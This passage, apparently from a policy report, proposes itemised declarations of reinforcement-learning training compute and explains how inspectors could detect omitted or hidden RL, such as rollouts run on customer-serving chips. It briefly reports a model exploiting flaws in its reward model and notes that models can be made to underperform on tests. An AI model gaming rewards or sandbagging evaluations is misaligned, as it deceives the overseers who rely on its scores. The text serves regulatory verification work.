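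Epoch AI had also checked its estimate against the run's duration. At 50 tokens per second, generating 8,000 successive batches of 4,000-token rollouts would take 7 to 8 days, and the real run took just over 8. But generators work on all the rollouts in a batch at once, so with enough chips the calculation gives the same duration for batches of 512 rollouts as for batches of 65,536. A run's duration is therefore weak evidence of its compute unless the number of chips is also known.

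Epoch AI estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek later put it at $202,000, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of five in dollars and roughly thirty in FLOP. The dollar error was smaller because Epoch AI also overestimated how efficiently the chips would run, which partly offset its overestimate of the number of operations.

DeepSeek trained R1 as a separate model from the same base as R1-Zero, partly on examples that R1-Zero had generated. This took another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. The RL behind R1 therefore took 1.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, or 5.3% if R1-Zero's training is included. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

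The correction lowers the baseline that Epoch AI used for o1 and o3, and R1's RL run no longer looks four times as large as Llama-Nemotron Ultra's. Nvidia used more GPU-hours than DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, on chips of roughly the same speed, so it probably used more operations as well.

On the corrected figures, even the Frontier Model Forum's 5% limit would let a developer leave out the RL run that more than quadrupled R1-Zero's AIME score.

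## The line items of a declaration, with a completed example

The European Union has a standard form on which developers record training compute, but it has no line for RL. The form proposed below gives RL and each of the other stages its own line. Existing rules or published recommendations already call for some of its lines.

### What the EU form covers

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to documenting each model they release, and may use its template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The form has one line for total training compute, which developers report to two significant figures for the EU's AI Office but only to an order of magnitude for national authorities. They also explain how they measured the total and give the training time in calendar days and chip-days. The stages of training appear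 only in a description of about 400 words, which needn't include compute figures.

Rounding alone can hide an RL run in a total compute figure. R1-Zero's RL took roughly 0.6% as much compute as its base model's pretraining, so the total rounds to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with or without it.

An official could try to recover a larger RL figure by estimating pretraining compute with the 6 × N × D rule and subtracting it from the total. That estimate requires the number of active parameters, but the form has a line only for total parameters. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has 32 billion active parameters and 1.04 trillion total parameters.

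The AI Office sees these entries only if it requests them, and it must state a legal basis and a purpose in each request. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. These safeguards could also cover a more detailed form.

### Breakdowns that developers already publish

A few developers publish more than the EU form requires. The Allen Institute splits its GPU-hours for Olmo 3 by stage, and DeepSeek does the same for R1. *R2-Write* (2026), a small research project on training models to write, has a cost table with 40 GPU-hours for fine-tuning, 580 for RL and separate dollar amounts for outside models, such as $81 for generating scoring rubrics.

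The closest match to the form proposed here comes from Thomson Reuters, which adapted an open Qwen model for legal, tax and news work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) calculates the model's training compute with the EU's hardware-based method and counts the 32 chips that scored rollouts in each RL stage as a separate block. The statements from OpenAI, xAI and Cursor about their RL contain no comparable breakdown.

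### Lines for the work before RL

The first line identifies the base model, its developer and its active parameters, and the second gives its pretraining tokens, FLOP and GPU-hours. Forecasters need this information to estimate how much a given amount of RL will add. A developer that trained its own base model can take the figures from its logs, but one that started from another company's model may have to estimate them or write "unknown". Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, which was already a reasoning model, so its model's history includes RL that another company carried out. The declaration should list every stage the starting model had already completed.

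Continued pretraining needs its own token and FLOP counts because a modest amount of well-chosen data can change how much a model gains from RL. The FLOP calculation is a single multiplication, but the developer has to decide where pretraining ended. A workable rule is to start the new line when the developer switches to a different data mixture or resumes training a finished model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 943.7 billion tokens of continued pretraining in its main stage. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, like V3, that comes to about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of V3's pretraining compute, which is enough for the choice of category to matter.

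The fine-tuning line covers the tokens the model trained on, and a separate entry covers the compute used to generate them, including discarded examples. If the declaration omits these entries, a reader may credit RL with skills the model learned from worked examples, and expect too much from the same RL on another model. Training logs give the token count, but the generation compute can take more effort to work out because several teams may have generated examples over many months.

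Compute figures can also hide the influence of an outside teacher. *DeepTrans* (2025), a translation project, fine-tuned a model on 4,000 translations by DeepSeek-R1. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with 2,000 for the RL that followed, but the model learned its style of reasoning from R1's examples. A declaration should therefore name each teacher and state how many tokens it supplied. Otherwise, a forecaster could mistake a distilled model for evidence that its developer has found a much more efficient training method.

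A developer that buys a teacher model's outputs may not know how much compute it took to generate them, but it will have an invoice. Casper and colleagues point out that such costs are unambiguous and auditable, so this line item can give the price instead of FLOP.

### Lines for each RL stage

A developer should fill in a new set of RL lines whenever it changes the length limit, the mix of tasks or the reward model. R1-Zero would have needed two sets, because DeepSeek doubled the length limit after step 8,200.

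The token line lists the tokens generated, the tokens trained on and the number of times the model trained on them. A reader can use these and the number of active parameters to recalculate most of the RL compute. The tokens trained on aren't enough alone, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The training software already counts tokens, so this line takes almost no extra work to produce.

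The settings line gives the number of steps, rollouts per step and per problem, and the maximum and average rollout length. A forecaster needs these figures to judge whether a curve from an earlier run still applies. The developer can copy most of them from a configuration file. The main drawback is that a competitor could learn something from them.

Generation and training each need a figure in FLOP and another in GPU-hours. The FLOP figures allow comparisons with thresholds and other models, while the GPU-hours help an inspector predict how long a state with a known number of chips would need to repeat the run. GPU-hours are of little use without the chip type and number format, because a chip's peak speed differs between formats. For Composer 2, Cursor used 4-bit numbers for part of the training calculation and 8-bit numbers for another part.

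These can be the hardest RL figures to collect. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained the model itself but had another company, Fireworks AI, run the generation on clusters in the United States and Europe. A developer with this arrangement should make sure before the run that its contract entitles it to the supplier's token counts and chip-hours.

The reward model line gives the size of any model that scored rollouts, its input and output tokens, and its FLOP and GPU-hours. In *DeepTrans*, 8 of the 16 chips ran DeepSeek-V3 as the reward model, so about half of the 2,000 GPU-hours went to a model that wasn't being trained. A reader who saw only the total would overestimate the GPU-hours for a similar run that used an answer-checking program that needs little compute. Developers can easily meter their own reward models but may have to estimate the compute for one they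 rent.

The task line gives the number of problems in each domain and, for agents, the number of separate environments they worked in. It helps a forecaster predict which abilities are likely to have improved. *DeepSeek-V3.2* already has a table of this kind for its agent training:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real |
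| Working with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic |

The general tasks came from 1,827 environments. DeepSeek had generated more, but kept only those with tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The declaration should count tasks after such filtering, since the discarded ones contributed nothing to training. Counting tasks is easy, but developers may object to revealing what they trained for. Broad categories would be enough for most forecasts, with more detail for dangerous fields such as cyberattacks.

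Discarded work needs two entries, because the RL total should include discarded rollouts but not abandoned runs. The figure for abandoned runs helps a reader estimate how much compute a developer without the same experience would need to build a similar model. This entry probably takes the most work to fill in, because somebody has to decide which experiments belonged to which model, but a rough estimate would do.

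### Scores and reasoning length

Readers can forecast the results of further RL only from the form's series of test scores, each listed with the RL compute used up to that point. The scores should come from tests separate from the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the model learned to exploit flaws in its helpfulness reward model. The reward rose while performance on complex reasoning fell, so a forecast based on the reward would have wrongly predicted an improvement.

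Developers usually test their models during training anyway. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the average answer is 20,000 tokens. Five such tests would add less than 0.01% to the compute of the invented run. Tests of agents can take much more compute. The developer should also save the model's weights at each point so it can run a new test later if a regulator asks.

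The last line gives the average number of tokens the model used for its final scores. DeepSeek reports this for two versions of V3.2. The standard version scored 78.3% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, with an average of 27,000 tokens. The other version, Speciale, had a weaker penalty for long answers during RL and scored 84.5% with an average of 45,000. Someone who saw only the scores could overestimate how well Speciale would do in a product that limits reasoning length. Evaluation software already records these token counts, so reporting them takes little extra work.

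The EU form has a line for inference compute, but it wouldn't serve this purpose. The developer chooses a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the compute it took. This figure shows roughly how much compute the model needs per token, but not how many tokens it needs to solve a problem.

### The full form, completed

The table below shows the form completed for the invented run of 1.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pretraining and RL compute entries come from the earlier calculation, and the rest are additional assumptions.

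Some of the lines are based on existing documents. The EU form requires the names of any models that the developer modified and a description of any that generated synthetic data. Erben and colleagues want developers to keep cluster specifications, utilisation rates, training duration and parameter counts for each training phase. Wilhelm and Kao recommend separate figures for rollouts, updates and scoring, while Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that includes discarded work. This report introduces the lines marked "proposed" as declaration requirements, although some developers already publish some of that information.

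| Line | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Base model | Developer's own, with no earlier post-training; 40 billion active parameters |
| Pretraining | 20 trillion tokens; 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP; 4.4 million GPU-hours |
| Continued pretraining (proposed) | 600 billion tokens; 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP; 133,000 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning (proposed) | 20 billion tokens; 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP; 4,400 GPU-hours |
| Generating the fine-tuning data (proposed) | 40 billion tokens, half of them discarded; 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP; 13,000 GPU-hours |
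| Outside teachers | One open model with 30 billion active parameters, which wrote all the fine-tuning examples |
| RL settings (proposed) | One stage of 12,500 steps; 20,000 rollouts per step, 16 per problem; average length 20,000 tokens, limit 64,000 |
| RL tokens (proposed) | 5 trillion generated; 3 trillion trained on, once each |
| RL generation | 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP; 2.2 million GPU-hours |
| RL training, including the old-model scoring pass | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP; 890,000 GPU-hours |
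| Reward model | 10 billion active parameters; read all 5 trillion tokens; 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP; 93,000 GPU-hours |
| RL tasks (proposed) | 400,000 in maths, 500,000 in coding, 250,000 in science and 100,000 for agents, in 5,000 environments |
| Discarded work | Rollouts, included above: 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. One abandoned RL run, not included: 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Scores during RL (proposed) | Five points on two tests, shown below |
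| Reasoning length (proposed) | Final maths score of 62% at an average of 18,000 tokens; 41% with a limit of 4,000 |

All GPU-hours are for chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. The total, excluding the abandoned run, is 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer also reports these scores:

| RL compute so far (FLOP) | Held-out maths problems | Cybersecurity test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8% |
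| 1.8 × 10²³ | 43% | 9% |
| 3.7 × 10²³ | 50% | 11% |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 57% | 15% |
| 1.46 × 10²⁴ | 62% | 21% |

An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 70% fits the maths scores. It predicts that doubling the RL compute would raise the score from 62% to about 66%. A straight line through the last two points predicts 67%, so the choice of formula hardly matters for a doubling. For ten times the compute, the curve predicts 69% and the line about 80%, and the data on the form aren't enough to tell which is right.

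Unlike the maths gains, the cybersecurity gains have grown with each doubling of RL compute, from 2 points to 4 and then 6, so there is no sign yet of a ceiling. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should ask for a new score well before the developer doubles RL compute again. The maths scores alone would have suggested the model was close to its limit.

### The short form

Many readers won't need all of this, and a small developer may not have the staff to produce it. A five-line version covers the essentials:

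| Line | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Base model, and all pretraining, including continued pretraining | Developer's own; 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning, including generation of its data | 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| RL, including rollouts, scoring and updates | 1.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Outside teachers | One open model, which wrote all the fine-tuning examples |
| Scores before and after RL, with final reasoning length | 30% and 62% on held-out maths problems; 18,000 tokens |

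The short form combines the two kinds of pretraining, which avoids arguments about where one ends and the other begins. A reader can add up the first three lines to check a legal threshold. A forecaster can compare releases built on the same base model, and roughly predict this model's general level from the results of similar models. The form shows that RL used 30% as much compute as pretraining and that the maths score doubled.

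It can't be used to forecast the gains from further RL, because curves with very different ceilings can pass through the same two scores. It also doesn't show whether the RL covered coding or cyberattacks, or how much of the RL compute went to discarded rollouts. The full form is therefore better for models near a threshold and for any model whose developer plans to add much more RL.

Developers could also use the two forms at different times. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when the developer allocates the compute, a more detailed one after training and another when the model is final. The short form would suit the first notification, with the developer entering planned compute figures and leaving the scores blank. The developer could submit the full form once training is complete.

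### One total or separate lines

The main argument for a single total is simplicity. The European Commission chose training compute as a measure partly because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A law then needs only one threshold, as in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

A total is also hard to game by relabelling. Suppose a law set separate limits for pretraining and RL. A developer close to the RL limit could generate thousands of solutions, keep the best, train the model to reproduce them and call the process fine-tuning. The label wouldn't change the total, provided the rules count all of these activities.

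Separate lines also depend on categories that may not last. Erben and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are blurring, that writing a rule for every technique is impractical, and that new techniques can appear in less than a year. The Frontier Model Forum objects to the work of assessing and reporting on every variant of a model, which it thinks would provide little extra information. This objection applies less strongly to separate compute lines, because a new release on the same base model could reuse the earlier entries and add only its own post-training compute.

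The main argument for separate lines is that two models with the same total compute can have very different abilities and prospects of further gains from RL. Casper and colleagues add an argument from financial accounting, where regulators receive itemised records because such records help to spot problems and encourage companies to be careful. Itemised compute reports would also show regulators how developers' spending is changing.

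Some existing legal tests require more than a compute total. To apply the one-third rule for modified models, which also appears in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an official needs separate figures for the original model and the modification.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a second company had done all the work after pretraining. For models below the 10²⁵ threshold, the EU guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If that means only the calculations that change the model, the modification comes to 18% of the original compute. If it also includes generating and scoring rollouts, the figure is 34%, just over the limit. An official with the full form can calculate both figures and apply whichever reading the courts eventually adopt. If the company had reported only a total, it would have to recalculate the figure itself.

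International agreements may need the split for a different reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that what inspectors must monitor depends on whether the agreement aims to limit pretraining, post-training or inference. If the danger can come only from a new, very large pretraining run, a pretraining figure may be enough. If capable models already exist and further training could make them dangerous, inspectors need the post-training figures, because a total that includes the original pretraining could hide a substantial new RL run.

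The total is therefore better for triggering a legal duty, while separate lines are better for forecasting, judging modifications and supporting agreements that limit a particular stage. Regulators can have both because the compute lines add up to the total. As long as legal duties depend only on the total, a developer gains little by moving compute between lines.

An agreement that limits RL specifically would bring back the incentive to relabel it, so the agreement should define RL by how the training works, not by what the developer calls it. One possible rule is to count any training on the model's own outputs in which scores determine which outputs the model learns from, or how strongly it learns from them. This would include training on only the model's best solutions, even if the developer calls it fine-tuning.

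## Checking a declaration and the ways it goes wrong

An inspector can find many errors in a compute declaration with simple arithmetic, before asking for access to any chips. The invented run used 1.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL on a model with 40 billion active parameters. Suppose the developer leaves out rollout generation and declares only 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 980,000 GPU-hours of RL, when the chips ran for 3.2 million. An inspector would catch this omission immediately with some checks and miss it with others.

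### Do the lines add up?

The settings line lists 12,500 steps of 20,000 rollouts, with an average length of 20,000 tokens, for a total of 5 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generation should have taken 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, but the declaration has no such entry.

Deleting the settings line wouldn't hide the omission. The reward model has 10 billion parameters and used 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, so it must have processed 5 trillion tokens. Even if the developer also deleted the reward model line, it would still be reporting 3 trillion tokens of training rollouts, which would have taken at least 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate. To hide the omission, the developer would have to falsify several lines consistently.

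Small mismatches often have innocent causes. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an RL run in which the software kept generating rollouts until it had enough problems with a mix of successes and failures. In some steps it generated up to 5.7 times the user's configured batch size. An inspector who multiplied the number of steps by that batch size would count far too few rollouts, so the token count should come from the logs.

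### Do the operations match the chip-hours?

Erben and colleagues compared operation counts with hardware-based estimates for 23 models. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap is unremarkable. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The figures were mostly for pretraining, and neither number works well for RL.

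Suppose the inspector learns from billing records that the whole project used 7.8 million GPU-hours, and converts them to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by assuming a typical pretraining utilisation of 30%. That is 1.3 times the total in the complete declaration and 1.4 times that in the incomplete one. Both ratios look normal, so this comparison wouldn't reveal that the incomplete declaration omits a whole category of work.

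For RL alone, the hardware-based and token-based estimates can differ more than tenfold even when nobody has done anything wrong. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the hardware-based estimate, assuming 30% utilisation, was about 19 times the token-based one. Erben and colleagues suggest resolving such differences by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates. For that run, the mean would be about 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than four times the token-based estimate, although the token count is much better evidence. Regulators should therefore use the token count for RL and keep the hardware estimate as a check.

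Comparing billed GPU-hours with declared GPU-hours is more useful. The billing records show 7.8 million, but the incomplete declaration accounts for only 5.6 million. The missing 2.2 million need an explanation, whatever the utilisation was.

A trustworthy record of the hours is hard to get. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data in order to bill customers. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. A developer could also split its work among several providers.

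Regulators could instead estimate chip-hours from electricity use, since the AI Act already requires providers to document a model's energy consumption. This is a weaker check because total energy use gives only a loose bound on computation when the operator is trying to hide something (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

### Is the utilisation plausible for RL?

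The inspector can also divide the declared operations by the number that the chips could have performed in the declared hours. The result depends on what the developer left out:

| RL lines | Complete | Generation left out | Only generation's FLOP left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.46 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours | 3.2 million | 0.98 million | 3.2 million |
| Implied utilisation | 13% | 30% | 9% |

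Hardware utilization of 30% is suspiciously high for RL, for which Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20%, even though it falls within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for training language models. A developer that reports unusually efficient RL may have left out generation.

But the 9% in the last column looks ordinary. To catch that version, the inspector needs separate figures for generation and training, which would show 2.2 million GPU-hours of generation with no operations.

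Unusually low or high values can have honest explanations. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run probably achieved only about 3.5%. Agent training can reach higher values than other RL because an agent reads much more than it writes, and chips process existing text efficiently. Gao and colleagues found that 77% to 86% of the tokens in their agent runs were text the model read.

### Do the scores fit a smooth curve?

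The invented run's maths scores rose from 30% to 62%, close to an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 70%. If the last score had been 68% instead, the same curve would imply about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, nearly five times the declared amount. The developer might have left some training out of the declaration, added worked examples from another model partway through, raised the limit on rollout length, or let the model reason for longer during the test. The form requires a new set of RL lines when the training settings change, so a jump without one is a reason to ask the developer what happened.

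This check doesn't detect omitted generation compute. If generation is a constant share of RL compute, leaving it out multiplies every compute figure by about 0.73, so the curve reaches each score at a lower declared compute but keeps the same shape.

Noise also limits the check, especially for coding scores, and a dishonest developer can invent scores that form a smooth curve. If the developer has saved the model's weights at each point, as the form recommends, the inspector can choose a point and repeat the test on those weights.

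### Is the finished model too good for its compute?

Scaling laws predict performance from compute, and Erben and colleagues propose also using them in reverse. If a model performed unusually well for its declared compute, that would be a reason to investigate.

A reasoning model has to be compared with other reasoning models, preferably ones with a similar base model and reasoning length. Almost every reasoning model with an accurate declaration would look as if it had a hidden pretraining run if it were compared with ordinary chat models.

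Even then, only large omissions stand out. The invented run's curve predicts a score of 60% for 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, and the model scores 62%, a difference too small to prompt an investigation. If the developer had declared only a tenth of its RL compute, the curve would predict 41%, and the 21-point gap would be obvious. But a better training method or a strong teacher model could also explain a gap that large.

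A normal score isn't proof of honesty either. Erben and colleagues note that developers can design or prompt models to underperform on tests.

### RL under another name

A developer might record RL compute as continued pretraining or fine-tuning, either to make the RL figure look small or because its teams use the terms differently. The total stays the same if the developer counts all the work, but the invented model would appear to score 62% before any RL, and a forecaster would wrongly expect all the rapid early gains from RL to be still to come.

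Dividing a run's operations by the product of its training tokens and parameters can reveal whether a developer has relabelled RL as continued pretraining. The result is about 6 for ordinary next-token training but about 12 for the invented RL run, which also includes generation, scoring and discarded rollouts. If the developer called that run continued pretraining, the usual figure of 6 would imply 6.1 trillion training tokens, but the developer could document only 3 trillion.

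If a developer also left out generation and scoring, the ratio would fall back to 6. The inspector would then have to look for unexplained chip-hours, or check a sample of the training data for answers that the model had generated and that had been selected by score.

### Reasoning learned from another model

When a model learns its reasoning from a teacher, the developer can accurately report a small amount of RL compute while leaving out the teacher's compute. The most useful evidence of this is the model's score and answer length before RL. A model that already reasons at length and scores highly before its first RL step, unlike R1-Zero, learned to do so elsewhere.

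Readers can learn very little about the teacher's influence from the compute lines. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

The use of an undeclared teacher model is probably the hardest of these failures to prove. An inspector should ask for invoices from model providers and a sample of the fine-tuning data. But invoices won't help if the developer copied the teacher's outputs from a public dataset, and the sample may not identify which model wrote them.

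### Rollouts on chips that serve users

A developer can generate rollouts on the same chips that serve its customers. This makes commercial sense because companies buy enough chips for their busiest moments, and many are idle the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real user traffic on eight chips and found that average compute utilisation was 18.9%. Their system, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, fills the idle time with rollouts. It keeps the customer-facing model and the model being trained loaded on the same chips, and gives users' requests priority. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, it raised RL throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems that used a fixed set of chips, while users' requests still met their response-time targets.

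If the developer's records list those chips as "serving users", the RL line will be missing most of its GPU-hours. The invented run needed 2.2 million GPU-hours for generation. A cluster of 10,000 serving chips provides 24 million GPU-hours in 100 days, so the rollouts would use about 9% of that. An inspector could easily mistake this for normal variation in demand.

Separating the two uses afterwards is difficult because, as Erben and colleagues note, software can't currently measure a chip's utilisation separately for each process running on it. A better approach is to compare the tokens the cluster generated with the tokens the company delivered to users. A large surplus needs an explanation, which might be RL, synthetic data or internal testing. Any RL tokens left out of the declaration's RL line should make up part of that surplus.

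### RL after the declaration

A declaration can be accurate when the developer files it and badly out of date a month later. One filed at the release of Olmo 3 Think 32B would have covered only a third of the RL steps behind Olmo 3.1 Think, which continued the same run.

Erben and colleagues expect this to become more common, because developers may move from separate training runs to continuous updates. For continuous training, they suggest that a developer notify the regulator when it commits to a plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

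A regulator also needs to know whether a deployed model is still the one the developer declared. The developer could file a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if the weights did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger version, in which secure hardware confirms that the evaluated and deployed models have the same code and weights. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A changed fingerprint would show that the model had been altered, but not how much RL the developer had added, so the regulator would still need an updated declaration.

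### Why RL is harder to see from outside

Pretraining usually uses thousands of tightly connected chips, which exchange large amounts of data after every step. In RL, most of the chips may only be generating text. Those chips don't need to be in the same building as the ones doing the training, or even in the same country, as Cursor's arrangement for Composer 2 showed.

This weakens one of the more practical proposals for limiting training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the data exchanged in a large training run. The proposal mainly concerns pretraining. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that communication limits might do little to slow RL, because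 so much of RL is inference.

The numbers for the invented run support that concern. Each step produces 400 million tokens of rollouts, which is less than 2 gigabytes of text at 4 bytes per token. The new weights are larger, at about 80 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, but developers can compress them. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights didn't change from one RL step to the next. By sending only the changes, they could update the generators in less than 20 seconds over an ordinary 20-gigabit connection. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

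Inspectors might also be able to look for those updates. A cluster that only serves users needs new weights when the company releases a new model, while the invented run's generators would need them 12,500 times in a standard arrangement. No one has tested whether inspectors could reliably recognise compressed updates.

Looking for suspicious buildings or network traffic is less promising. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays on its internal network, and that an operator can disguise the rest. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Smaller sites are poorly suited to pretraining a frontier model, but they could generate rollouts.

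### Telling training from inference

Several 2026 studies show that inspectors can often distinguish training from inference without seeing the model or its data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy across 17 language models. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters.

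In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from chips' own readings of power, temperature and memory use. They achieved 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. The method assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require more secure hardware.

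Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from a whole data centre's power use. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the power supply. Their detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. But the recordings were simulated, and other work can also produce the regular rhythm that the method detects. They didn't test training that isn't synchronised across chips.

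RL may not have the rhythm the detector relies on. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours, an average of 69 seconds per step. The trainers may produce a faster rhythm as they process each step's rollouts in smaller batches, but nobody appears to have tested whether the detector would pick it up.

The larger problem is that all three methods look for signs of a model being updated. A chip that generates rollouts doesn't update anything, so a perfect detector would correctly classify its work as inference. In the invented run, 69% of the RL GPU-hours would be classified this way. The training workloads in these studies were mainly ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the methods would work on RL.

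Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical signature of an operator's declared work, then looked for anything that didn't match. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. The test used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters. If the operator secretly ran training while the inspector made the reference recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Rollout generation would probably go undetected even with a clean recording, because it involves the same reading and writing of text as the declared inference.

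Usage patterns might distinguish rollouts from customer requests. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that user requests arrive unpredictably, while RL software launches large batches of tasks it has chosen. Gao and colleagues also found that three quarters of the rollouts in a batch finished within the first 30% of the generation time. A cluster that repeatedly starts at full load and then empties is therefore worth investigating.

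RL has no single traffic pattern to search for. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) reports that in one company's traffic, maths-style RL had short inputs and long outputs, while agent training had long inputs, short outputs and many turns. Both can resemble customers' work, and companies also process large batches of documents for customers overnight. Asynchronous RL, which starts new rollouts as old ones finish, would smooth out the load.

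An inspector could also check which model wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) verifies inference by comparing the generated tokens with those predicted by a trusted copy of the model. The inspector could apply this to a sample of supposed customer traffic. Rollouts from a model still in training should match the released version's predictions less closely, although the difference might be too small to detect late in a run. DiFR was built to check that customers get correct inference, and its use for finding hidden RL is untested.

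### Accounting for every chip-hour

The most promising approach for RL is compute accounting, which doesn't depend on recognising training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which an operator declares everything its chips did, and inspectors rerun samples of that work on a trusted cluster. Inspectors then check that the declared work adds up to the total the chips should have performed. Hidden rollout generation would appear as unexplained chip-hours or as work that doesn't match its description when rerun.

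To check a declaration, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently each kind of work should run. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem, and it is especially difficult for RL. If inspectors accept any utilisation between 5% and 20%, an operator could declare 1 million GPU-hours of real generation as 4 million and use the other 3 million for something else. Inspectors would need measurements from comparable RL runs to narrow that range.

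Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, including chip security features, network monitors, power sensors and interviews with staff, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Their report covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months, so a developer that spread its rollouts over many small sites might fall outside its scope.

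Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. An employee who has seen the training logs would know whether the chips marked as serving users had also been generating rollouts. Baker and colleagues caution that how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.
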